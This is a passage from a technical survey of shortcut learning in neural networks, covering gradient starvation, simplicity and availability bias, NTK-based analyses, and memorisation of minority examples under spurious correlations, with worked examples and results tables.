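Simple statistics of the data show the same difference. x₃ averages 0.8 in examples labelled +1 and −0.8 in those labelled −1. x₁ and x₂ each average zero in both classes, and only their covariance, which reflects how often the two bits agree, depends on the label. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks trained with SGD first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how their covariances differ, and only later more complex statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks just favour patterns that are very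 common in their training data, which tend to be simple.

### Confident answers produce little gradient

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. This loss depends on the margin, which is the network's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The margin is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident in it. The gradient weights each example by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The weight is close to 1 for a confident wrong answer.

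As the network learns to copy x₃, its margin rises to some value m on the majority examples and falls to −m on the minority examples. Each majority example then contributes less to the gradient and each minority example contributes more, but there are few minority examples. The majority examples pull the network towards x₃ and the minority examples pull it away, and these effects cancel when m reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). With λ = 0.1, this is ln 9, or about 2.2.

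At this margin, each majority example has weight λ and each minority example has weight 1 − λ. The gradients from both groups point towards x₁x₂, which is right for every example, so they add up instead of cancelling. Their total is (1 − λ)λ + λ(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ at the start of training, when every example had weight ½. After the network learns x₃, its gradient towards the core feature is therefore only 4λ(1 − λ) times as strong as it would be without the spurious correlation. Qiu, Kuang and Goel derive this factor in *Complexity Matters* (2024) for a network in which one part has learned the spurious feature as well as possible and the rest still outputs almost nothing.

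| Minority share λ | Margin at which the pull towards x₃ stops | Gradient towards the core feature, relative to no spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.004 |

If there are no minority examples at all, nothing stops the margin from growing, and the gradient towards the core feature fades towards zero.

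### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their theoretical example, every member of a class has one feature, and some also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. The first feature makes the network confident before the second can become useful. Training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident about every member. If a tenth of the members have the second feature, under the theorem's assumptions the network can be at most 72 per cent confident about an input that has only that feature.

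They also tested this by training a network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. The shapes that distinguish cats from dogs were still visible. The network correctly classified every test picture that had been altered in the same way, but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) generalised the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. In one example, they trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, switching to Adam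 or adding standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features overlap slightly across examples and the network is so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. But the definition compares networks at the end of training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking from step to step.

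They also discuss a hypothetical chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by learning to read the arrows, and after that, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the problem is the network's failure to learn chess from a book that contains what it would need, rather than the arrows themselves. Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is reliable, because it may keep the network from fitting accidental details.

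### The XOR model in three phases

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the gradients through a whole training run without linearising the network. The data are the strings of d bits described earlier. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two bits, which is +1 only when they differ. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Each hidden unit starts with an input weight vector of small length θ in a random direction and an output weight of θ or −θ.

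The proof divides each unit's weights into parts, including the weight on x₃ and the signal, which is the combination of x₁ and x₂ that helps to predict the label. For a unit with a positive output weight, the signal is x₁ − x₂, which is nonzero only when the bits differ. For a unit with a negative output weight, it is x₁ + x₂. Four ReLU units are enough to compute XOR perfectly, as ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), because each absolute value takes two units.

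Phase Ia corrects the signs of the weights on x₃. A unit with a positive output weight should be active when x₃ is +1, but about half of these units start with a negative weight on x₃. These weights start very small, at about θ/√d in size, and the gradient moves them at a speed proportional to θ, so they cross zero after about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. With long inputs, this is a very small part of the run.

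In Phase Ib, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. Its gradient is proportional to the unit's output weight, and the output weight's gradient is proportional to the weight on x₃, so each speeds up the other. The core feature's signal also grows exponentially, at a comparable rate, but it starts smaller by a factor of √d. After about (log log d)/η steps, the network's answer equals x₃ on nearly all inputs. The core feature is still far behind at this point, though nothing has slowed its growth.

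Phase II takes up most of the run. The margins are nearly equal and opposite, positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples. As the margins grow in size, the weight on x₃ grows more slowly, as gradient starvation would suggest. The signal is now suppressed because the upper limit on its growth contains the factor e^(−m), where m is the average size of the margin. By the end of the run, the signal has grown only by a factor of some power of log d.

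### The theorem and its condition

Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that, when there is no spurious feature, this kind of network can learn XOR from a number of examples that is about d times a power of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a sample of this order is not enough when the spurious feature x₃ is present. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority examples and to 0 on the minority examples, where guessing would give one half, because it copies x₃.

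The result has two versions, depending on the size of the initial weights. With moderately small weights, the number of examples matches Glasgow's up to factors of log log d. With much smaller weights, the number of steps matches Glasgow's but the batches are far larger, so the network still fails after seeing much more data than it would need to learn XOR alone.

The theorem requires the minority share λ to shrink faster than 1/log d. By the end of the run, the margin has grown to about log log d, so each majority example has a weight of about 1/log d in the gradient. If λ is smaller than this, the majority examples together still outweigh the minority examples, and the weight on x₃ keeps growing. The proof of suppression depends on that growth. The analysis of Phases Ia and Ib also holds for a constant λ.

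Because 1/log d falls slowly, from 0.22 for 100 bits to 0.07 for a million, the minority share does not have to be tiny. These figures are only a guide, since the theorem describes a limit and does not give a cut-off for any particular d.

The simulation with d = 100 and λ = 0.1 shows the same phases. The network had ten hidden units, and each batch contained 5,000 fresh examples. Some weights on x₃ first shrank to zero and changed sign. All the weights on x₃ then grew rapidly and levelled off, while the signal stayed small. This happened even though about 500 examples in every batch contradicted the shortcut.

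The theorem covers only two-layer networks trained on Boolean inputs with one core feature and one spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect networks with three or more layers to be hard to analyse.

### A minority share that stays the same

They also ran simulations with larger minority shares, which ended differently. The weight on x₃ rose past the level at which the opposing pulls cancel, then fell. This weakened the suppression, and several hidden units learned the signal at around step 500. With a large enough minority share, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

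There is no full proof for this case, but LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified model with a single hidden unit. Once the pull towards x₃ has stopped, the signal grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This rate is 0.40 for λ = 0.1, 0.09 for λ = 0.01 and 0.014 for λ = 0.001. It is positive for every minority share λ between zero and one half, so in this model the core feature always overtakes the spurious one eventually, but the time this takes grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

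Qiu and colleagues had found the same pattern in experiments with more complex features. Their core feature is a function of some of the input bits, and their spurious feature is a simpler function of other bits. In one version, both features are parities, or products of bits. For example, the core feature might be the product of ten bits and the spurious feature the product of four others. In the other version, both are staircases. A staircase is the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term has one more bit than the last. A typical pair has a core staircase of degree 14 and a spurious one of degree 7. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples and measured how long it took to get about 97.5 per cent of answers right on data in which the two features were unrelated.

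The simpler the spurious feature, the longer the network generally took to learn the core feature. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The minority share made little difference to the training time until it fell below about 0.2, after which the training time rose steeply. Even with a minority share of 0.01, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly.

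Qiu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this threshold. The first is that their formula multiplies the spurious feature's initial gradient by 1 − 2λ, so a slightly simpler spurious feature has the stronger gradient only if the correlation is strong. For products of four and ten bits in a 21-bit input, with λ = 0.1, the formula gives the spurious bits about 16 times the gradient of the core bits, measured relative to the irrelevant bits. The second is that the spurious feature is harder to unlearn when the minority share is small. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) would also produce an apparent threshold, because dividing by it slows learning by a factor of 1.6 when λ is 0.2, 2.8 when it is 0.1 and 25 when it is 0.01.

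The theorem and these experiments are compatible. Qiu and colleagues keep the minority share constant and train for as long as needed, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar limit the number of examples and let the minority share shrink as inputs get longer. When λ is small, the remaining gradient towards the core feature is roughly proportional to λ, so halving the minority share about doubles the time needed to learn that feature. The theorem therefore describes a network that has run out of data, and does not rule out that the same network would learn XOR with more training.

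In both cases, the network trains on each example only once, so memorising the exceptions would not lower the loss. The dependence on x₃ must therefore come from the order in which gradient descent learns features.

### Separate subnetworks, and a spurious feature that stays

A network that learns the core feature also keeps the spurious one. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, nearly every hidden unit ended up with large weights either on the spurious bits or on the core bits. The units with large weights on the core bits, or core units, were those that had not gained large weights on the spurious bits early in training. A four-layer network divided in the same way, with core units in one layer drawing mainly on core units in the layer below. LaBonte and Muthukumar also saw separate groups of units in their simulations with larger minority shares.

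Qiu and colleagues explain part of this with an idealised calculation. If a unit's weights on the spurious bits are large enough, those bits alone determine whether it is active. The gradient for each core bit then averages to exactly zero over the unit's active examples, so the unit cannot switch to the core feature. Such units use up capacity, and a small network may have too few others left to learn the core feature at all.

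The evidence for separate subnetworks in image classifiers is weaker. Qiu and colleagues used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They refitted the last layer of a trained network twice, once to predict the type of bird and once to predict the background. The two fits relied on 135 and 72 units and shared six, about as many as two random selections of those sizes would share from the 1,622 units active before refitting. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the two fits shared 12 units, compared with about 14 expected by chance. So the small overlap does not show that training had separated the features.

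In the Boolean experiments, the spurious feature also stayed in the network for as long as training continued, unless the correlation was weak. With a minority share of 0.1, the spurious feature was still easy to read from the hidden units after the network had learned the core feature, but with a share of about 0.4 it gradually faded.

The network keeps the spurious feature because using it lowers the loss. Suppose the core units contribute a margin c to every example, and the spurious units add s to the margin of majority examples and subtract s from that of minority examples. For any finite c, the loss is lowest at a positive value of s, because a small positive s lowers the loss on the many majority examples by more than it raises the loss on the few minority ones. Qiu and colleagues write that the best s goes to zero as c grows, but their formula for the loss gives a limit of half of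 log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of minority examples. With λ = 0.1, the best s falls from 2.2 at c = 0 toward 1.1 as c grows. The network can still answer every example correctly, since c is then much larger than s, but further training on the same distribution does not push it to drop the spurious feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can then help, because the network has already learned the core feature.

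### When the spurious feature does not come first

With parities, the network learned the spurious feature almost completely before it began to learn the core one, but with staircases it learned both at the same time. The first term of a staircase is a single bit, so a core staircase has a strong gradient from the start, and each term the network learns makes the next one easier to learn. This matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which use an early model's mistakes to find the minority examples, because those mistakes are a poor guide if the model has already learned part of the core feature.

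The order also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, in two-layer linear networks. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first. The simplified Muon makes equally large updates in every direction, however weak the gradient, and learns all the components at the same speed. This may not make it safer, because earlier work suggests that faster learning can come with a greater reliance on spurious features.

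Random variation between batches can also change the order. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise from small batches makes Muon learn features one at a time, as gradient descent does. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about noise in gradient descent itself. It models training as a game between examples, assumes that the network has separate subnetworks for different features, and derives that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while small random batches favour core features. This need not conflict with the XOR theorem. LaBonte and Muthukumar train with SGD, but their theorem requires batches so large that each step follows the average gradient with very little noise.

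## Why an easily read input can beat a more reliable one

In the XOR model, the network learns x₃ first because x₃ predicts the label by itself, while x₁ and x₂ are useful only together. Two features that each predict the label alone can still differ in how easily a network learns them. One may need a single threshold while the other needs several, or one may fill most of an image while the other fills a small corner. In experiments with artificial data, such differences determined which feature a network used, and networks sometimes used the easier feature even when it was less reliable.

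### One threshold against four

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label. In the first coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at 0 separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate across five separate intervals, called slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds. A coordinate counts as simpler if a decision boundary that uses it alone needs fewer linear pieces. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so the network does not receive any of them as a separate input.

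To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers randomised some of them. In each example, they replaced the coordinate's value with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, which keeps the range of values but breaks the link with the label. They then measured the AUC, which is how well the network's outputs rank one class above the other. When they randomised only the first coordinate, the AUC fell to 0.5, no better than chance. When they randomised only the other 49, it stayed at 1.0 and the network's confidence hardly changed.

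This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 slab coordinates available. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the first coordinate reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

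In another dataset, the simple coordinate was also less reliable. A tenth of the examples had a first coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of class, so the best single threshold was right 95 per cent of the time. The other coordinates, now with seven slabs each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks again used only the first coordinate, which lowered their accuracy to about 95 per cent even on ordinary held-out data. Their training accuracy was between 98 and 100 per cent, so they must have memorised many of the ambiguous examples. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not help, although Shah and colleagues note that some other variant of SGD might.

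They also prove a theorem for a smaller dataset in which one coordinate equals the label, a second is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, and the rest are noise. In a two-layer ReLU network where only the first layer is trained, the weights on the first coordinate soon exceed those on the second by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates. If −1 and +1 are equally common, the second coordinate averages zero in both classes, like x₁ and x₂ in the XOR model, so its initial gradient is small.

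These datasets have an advantage over real images because their designers know exactly what the features are. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues provide one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

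### Colour, size, shape and angle

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which visual features networks use when all of them are equally predictive. Using a method they called WCST-ML, they trained networks on pictures of simple shapes. The shape's colour, size, type and angle each had three classes and always varied together, so any of the four was enough to predict the label. The test pictures contained all combinations. A network that classifies only by colour therefore gets every test picture right when colour defines the correct answer, and a third of them right when another feature does.

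Three architectures classified mainly by colour. A plain layered network and a vision Transformer used only colour, while a convolutional network also picked up some information about size, shape and angle, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size took its place. On photographs of faces, with two classes per cue, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This order was the same in all three architectures and varied little over ten runs with different initial weights.

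Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each cue. Their theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something, but it can't be calculated in general. They instead trained convolutional networks of various sizes on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest with a training error below one per cent. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For angle, even 273,000 were not enough. This is the same order as in the contest between cues.

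One proposed explanation is that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, so solutions based on simple cues take up more of the space of possible weights. To test this, researchers took networks that classified by a particular cue, disturbed their weights and retrained them on ambiguous pictures. Networks that had classified by colour still did so after large disturbances, while those that had classified by size, shape or angle increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew. But the test cannot show whether networks switched because there are more colour solutions or because gradient descent finds them faster.

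### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the raw input.

Each artificial example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred above zero if the label is +1 and equally far below zero if it is −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. Centres at ±1.28 give a predictivity of 0.9, and centres at ±1.04 give 0.85.

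The network receives a list of 100 numbers rather than the two features themselves. The researchers produce this list by multiplying each feature by its own random direction and adding the results. Before adding them, they can make a feature more or less available in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature by a constant, to represent a stronger signal or one repeated in many places. Nesting passes it through layers of a random nonlinear network, so a model has more steps to undo. The researchers add no other noise to the input, so a model could in principle recover both features exactly, however weak one of them is.

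Neither feature fully determines the label here, so "core" has a looser meaning than in the three-bit example and refers to the feature that is more predictive but less available. Making some use of the shortcut feature is therefore not a mistake. In the main experiments, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With that correlation, and predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. It is right 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the core feature alone.

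Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut feature minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. They measure reliance by comparing how closely the answers follow the sign of each feature across a grid of 900 combinations of the two. Reliance runs from −1 for a model that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut feature.

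The standard network, which had eight layers and ReLU activations, relied too much on the more amplified of two equally predictive features. The bias persisted when the shortcut feature was less predictive than the core feature (0.85 versus 0.9) but 64 times as amplified. In one plotted network, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks also relied too much on a feature with little nesting when the alternative was more deeply nested.

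Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. If a feature becomes 64 times as large, a linear model can give the same output with a weight 1/64 as large, so the best linear fit does not depend on the scale of the features.

### The size of an object in a picture

In an image, the natural equivalent of amplification is the number of pixels a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures with a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature and the square's colour encoded the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on pictures in which the circle was up to five times as large as the square. When the two features were equally predictive, the shortcut bias grew with the relative size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large, the network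 relied too much on its colour even if that colour was less predictive than the square's. This may partly explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

They tested this on Waterbirds, the collection in which the background usually matches the type of bird. In training, the type of bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and the researchers varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, the network made many more errors on birds in front of the wrong background, and its errors increased much more than those of an optimal classifier. The network did better on these pictures if the training images had larger birds, or if the researchers had removed patches of the background or its colour. These changes don't alter how well the background predicts the label, so the improvement is evidence that availability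 has an effect in addition to predictivity.

### What a very wide network learns first

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives a mathematical account of availability. It describes training in a very wide network, where each weight moves so little that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights stays almost constant. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies their gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The sum indicates how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

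Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this kernel to define features. Calculating it for every pair of training examples gives a square matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of outputs across the training set, and the network learns each one independently of the others. With the squared-error loss, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. For example, if one eigenvalue is ten times another, the network has learned only 21 per cent of the slower pattern when it has learned 90 per cent of the faster one. Eigenfunctions extend these patterns to all possible inputs.

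Amplifying a feature can raise its eigenvalue. In a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs, and a feature with amplification a contributes a² times the product of its values in those inputs. If two features are uncorrelated and have separate directions, amplifying one of them 64 times multiplies its eigenvalue by 64², or 4,096, so gradient descent learns it much sooner. Amplification alone does not explain a lasting bias, because a linear network trained for long enough would also learn the other feature.

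The theorems of Hermann and colleagues address the trained network and assume that the examples of each class lie very close to their average. Under this assumption, a linear network has a single eigenfunction that mixes both features, with more weight on the amplified one, and a ReLU network has two eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue. The two features therefore do not have separate eigenvalues in either network. Hermann and colleagues then calculate how the learned function responds to a slight change in the amplification of either feature.

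In a linear network, the response is the same for both features. In a ReLU network, it is stronger for the feature with the larger product of amplification and average distance from zero. When the shortcut feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, their average distances from zero are 1.04 and 1.28, so the response to the shortcut is stronger once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the core feature. But the difference is tiny for a small change in amplification, because it appears only in the ninth derivative of the response. The proof also replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It shows the direction of the bias in this simplified model, not its size in the experiments.

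### A feature that most examples share

Lim and colleagues find that even linear networks can be biased if most of the training examples share the spurious feature. They model the data as clusters of points, with large clusters for the majority examples and small ones for the minority. If the directions from the origin to the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is V + πm², where π is the share of examples in the cluster, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. If the centres are equally far from the origin, the network learns the directions of the larger clusters faster.

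The size of a cluster also affects the fully trained network. With the squared-error loss, the weight that the best linear function puts on a cluster's direction has the size

πm / (V + πm²).

If one cluster has 45 per cent of the examples and another has 5 per cent, both at a distance of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when V, the variance within clusters, is 0.5. They are 0.98 and 0.83 when V is 0.01, and equal when V is zero. Putting weight on a direction helps mainly the examples in one cluster but adds noise to the output for all examples, so it is less worthwhile when the cluster is small. The theorems of Hermann and colleagues assume almost no variance within clusters, which removes this effect and explains why the two papers reach different conclusions about linear networks.

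The result also shows that gradient starvation cannot fully explain shortcuts, since it requires a loss that produces little gradient when answers are confident. Lim and colleagues consider adding a penalty for large outputs to the logistic loss as a remedy. They prove that as this penalty grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the squared-error boundary, which still depends on cluster size.

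They acknowledge that a larger eigenvalue does not always mean a larger weight in the trained network. Moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower the final weight on its direction. They therefore restrict their conclusions to clusters at similar distances from the origin.

### A game between training examples

The kernel account treats the gradients as fixed, but in networks of ordinary width they change during training. The game model in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* accounts for this change. Each training example has two possible strategies, which are for its gradient to mainly strengthen a subnetwork for the core feature or one for the shortcut feature. The payoff is the reduction in the example's own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and a few examples switch at random.

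An example gains most when the network's update points in the same direction as the example's own gradient, so the two stable outcomes are all examples following the core strategy and all following the shortcut strategy. If each step uses the full dataset, an example's payoff depends on the average behavior of all examples. Under the theorem's conditions, the core strategy gives the higher payoff only when more than half of the examples follow it. As random switches between strategies become rarer, the probability that all examples end up on the shortcut strategy approaches one.

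Random batches change this because a few core examples may land in the same batch. The update from that batch then suits them fully, however rare they are in the dataset. If the shortcut subnetwork has received more training so far, these core examples have a higher payoff than shortcut examples because they have more loss left to remove. With enough training examples, the probability that every example ends up on the core strategy approaches one as random switches become rarer, so an available feature may lose its early advantage.

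Besides separate subnetworks, the theorem assumes that every example has exactly two features. It also assumes the rule by which strategies spread instead of deriving it from gradient descent. The experimental check used handwritten digits in two colours, with the colour matching the class in 90 per cent of cases. Networks reached 97.10 per cent test accuracy when trained on the full dataset at each step and 98.06 per cent with batches of 128. This difference is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because the test digits had the same colour pattern as the training digits. The gradients are more direct evidence, since they separated the examples by colour after full-dataset training and by digit class after training in small batches.

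The paper defines a shortcut by how a trained model behaves, so it is impossible to know whether a feature is a shortcut before there is a model to test. For example, colour is a shortcut relative to digit class if the model tends to give different answers for two digits that differ in colour but not in class, and the same answer for two digits that differ in class but not in colour. One theorem establishes that any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut, but the proof uses the model's own answers as the shortcut feature.

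### Can availability be measured before training?

If a feature counts as available because networks end up using it, then availability can't explain why they use it. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity in their artificial data by setting the amplification themselves. In the original Waterbirds images, the background's predictivity does not account for the network's behaviour, so they infer that the background is more available than the bird. They then test that inference by changing the bird's size and the background.

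Researchers can estimate availability in several ways without training a model on competing features. Scimeca and colleagues trained on one cue at a time, and their weight counts gave the right order for four cues. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), which found that when two image features were equally predictive, training usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Another measure, the share of pixel variation that each feature accounts for, can be calculated without a network. In the coloured digits of the game-theory paper, this share is 25.4 per cent for colour and 16.6 per cent for digit class.

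Lim and colleagues propose a kernel-based measure of how closely a candidate set of labels, such as the colour of each digit, matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In principle, this works on a network that has not yet trained on the task. In their main experiments on photographs, however, they chose the candidate labels after looking at the trained network's answers on the test set. For Waterbirds, they divided the test images into four groups and gave each group the label that the network gave to most of its images.

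| Bird | Background | Network's answer is "waterbird" | Shortcut label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 92.7% | Waterbird |
| Waterbird | Land | 47.2% | Landbird |
| Landbird | Water | 24.0% | Landbird |
| Landbird | Land | 0.6% | Landbird |

These shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels, but the evidence is thin. The two sets of labels differ only for waterbirds on land, which the network split almost evenly between the two classes. They agree on 98.7 per cent of the training images, so they would differ on only six or seven images in each sample of 500. After 1,000 training steps with the logistic loss, the difference in availability averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.045. With the squared-error loss, it was 0.018, with a spread of 0.008. The network's test answers matched the shortcut labels about 83 per cent of the time and the true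 labels about 82 per cent.

The measure was more informative on photographs of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was the spurious feature. In a randomly initialised ResNet-18, the colour-based labels had higher availability than the true ones, and the network came to rely on colour. In a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image collection that includes dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability, and the network relied more on them. So availability depends on the network's initial weights as well as the data.

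Lim and colleagues also report a case in which the measure fails. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40 per cent smaller and trained a network from random initial weights. On the test set, its answers matched the background more closely than the type of bird, although the background had the lower availability. The network had first learned to answer "landbird" for every image, which is right for 78 per cent of the training data. The true labels are closer to that constant answer than the background labels are, so the type of bird had the higher availability. The measure can therefore miss a feature that the network learns after another shortcut.

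All these methods also require someone to think of the feature first. In Scimeca and colleagues' face experiment, networks perfectly classified pictures with the training combinations, but ethnicity, gender and age could not fully explain their accuracy. The networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

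## Memorising the exceptions to a spurious rule

If 50 of 1,000 training examples contradict a spurious rule, a large network can still reach zero training error while following the rule on new examples. It memorises the 50 exceptions through details that no other example shares, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind a bird. Memorising lowers the loss because ordinary training repeats the same examples many times. It didn't help in the XOR simulations, where each training step used new examples.

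### A thousand examples with fifty exceptions

A linear model is enough to show why training may favour this arrangement. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the training set has 950 majority and 50 minority examples. The spurious feature is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label only in the majority examples. The core feature's sign always matches the label, but its value is only +0.1 or −0.1. Each of the 1,000 training examples also has its own noise input, which is 2 in that example and 0 in all others, including new ones.

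Suppose every training example must have a margin (the output multiplied by the label) of at least 1. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 10 on it, so its squared weights sum to 100. A model that uses the spurious feature instead needs a weight of only 1 on it to give the 950 majority examples a margin of 1. The 50 minority examples then have a margin of −1, but the model can raise each to 1 by putting a weight of 1 or −1 on that example's own noise input. Its squared weights then sum to 1 + 50 = 51, about half the total for the core feature.

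The solution with the smallest sum, 32.6, mixes the two. Its core part adds 0.33 to every margin, while its spurious part adds 0.60 for majority examples and subtracts 0.60 for minority examples. The noise inputs make up any shortfall in training but add nothing on new examples. There, the margin is 0.93 for majority examples and −0.28 for minority examples, so the model gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. It scores 100 per cent in training and 95 per cent on an ordinary held-out test.

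Without the noise inputs, the model could fit all 1,000 examples only with a core weight of at least 10, and it would then be right on every new example. With these numbers, it would also be right if at least 90 of the 1,000 examples were exceptions, because the core part would then outweigh the spurious part.

The sum of squared weights matters because it determines which classifier gradient descent approaches. When a linear model can classify the whole training set correctly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights grow without limit while their proportions converge to those of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for a given length, or norm, of the weight vector. Equivalently, it has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

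In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on similar data with a minority share of 0.1. Without noise specific to each example, the model learned the spurious feature first and then switched to the core feature. With such noise, it memorised the minority examples and never switched. They also prove that under certain conditions, including a very large training set and almost no penalty on the weights, the predictions of a model with noise inputs follow the spurious feature on nearly every new example, even if the minority share is just below one half.

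Image networks also show evidence of memorisation. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's confidence in a Waterbirds training picture depended on having trained on that picture, and found a greater dependence for birds in front of the wrong background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised minority examples to a small portion of a network's neurons. In *FairDropout* (2025), switching off the neurons most critical to a memorised minority example improved test accuracy on the worst group in about 75 per cent of cases. This suggests that memorisation can actively harm accuracy on new examples.

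### Larger models and the worst group

In this example, the noise inputs give the model its capacity to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied that capacity in image classifiers by changing the size of the model. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to reach zero training error. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and recorded the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the four groups.

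On CelebA, the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The model was a small convolutional network, ResNet-10, trained at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, the model took the features that a pretrained network extracts from each picture and passed them through up to 10,000 fixed random units, and only the output weights were trained.

The main experiments also used a loss reweighted so that each group counted equally, however few examples it had. With this loss, small models did fairly well on the worst group, but large ones did badly.

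| Training | Model size | Worst-group error, CelebA | Worst-group error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All sizes | Over 50% | About 44% |
| Reweighted | Best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
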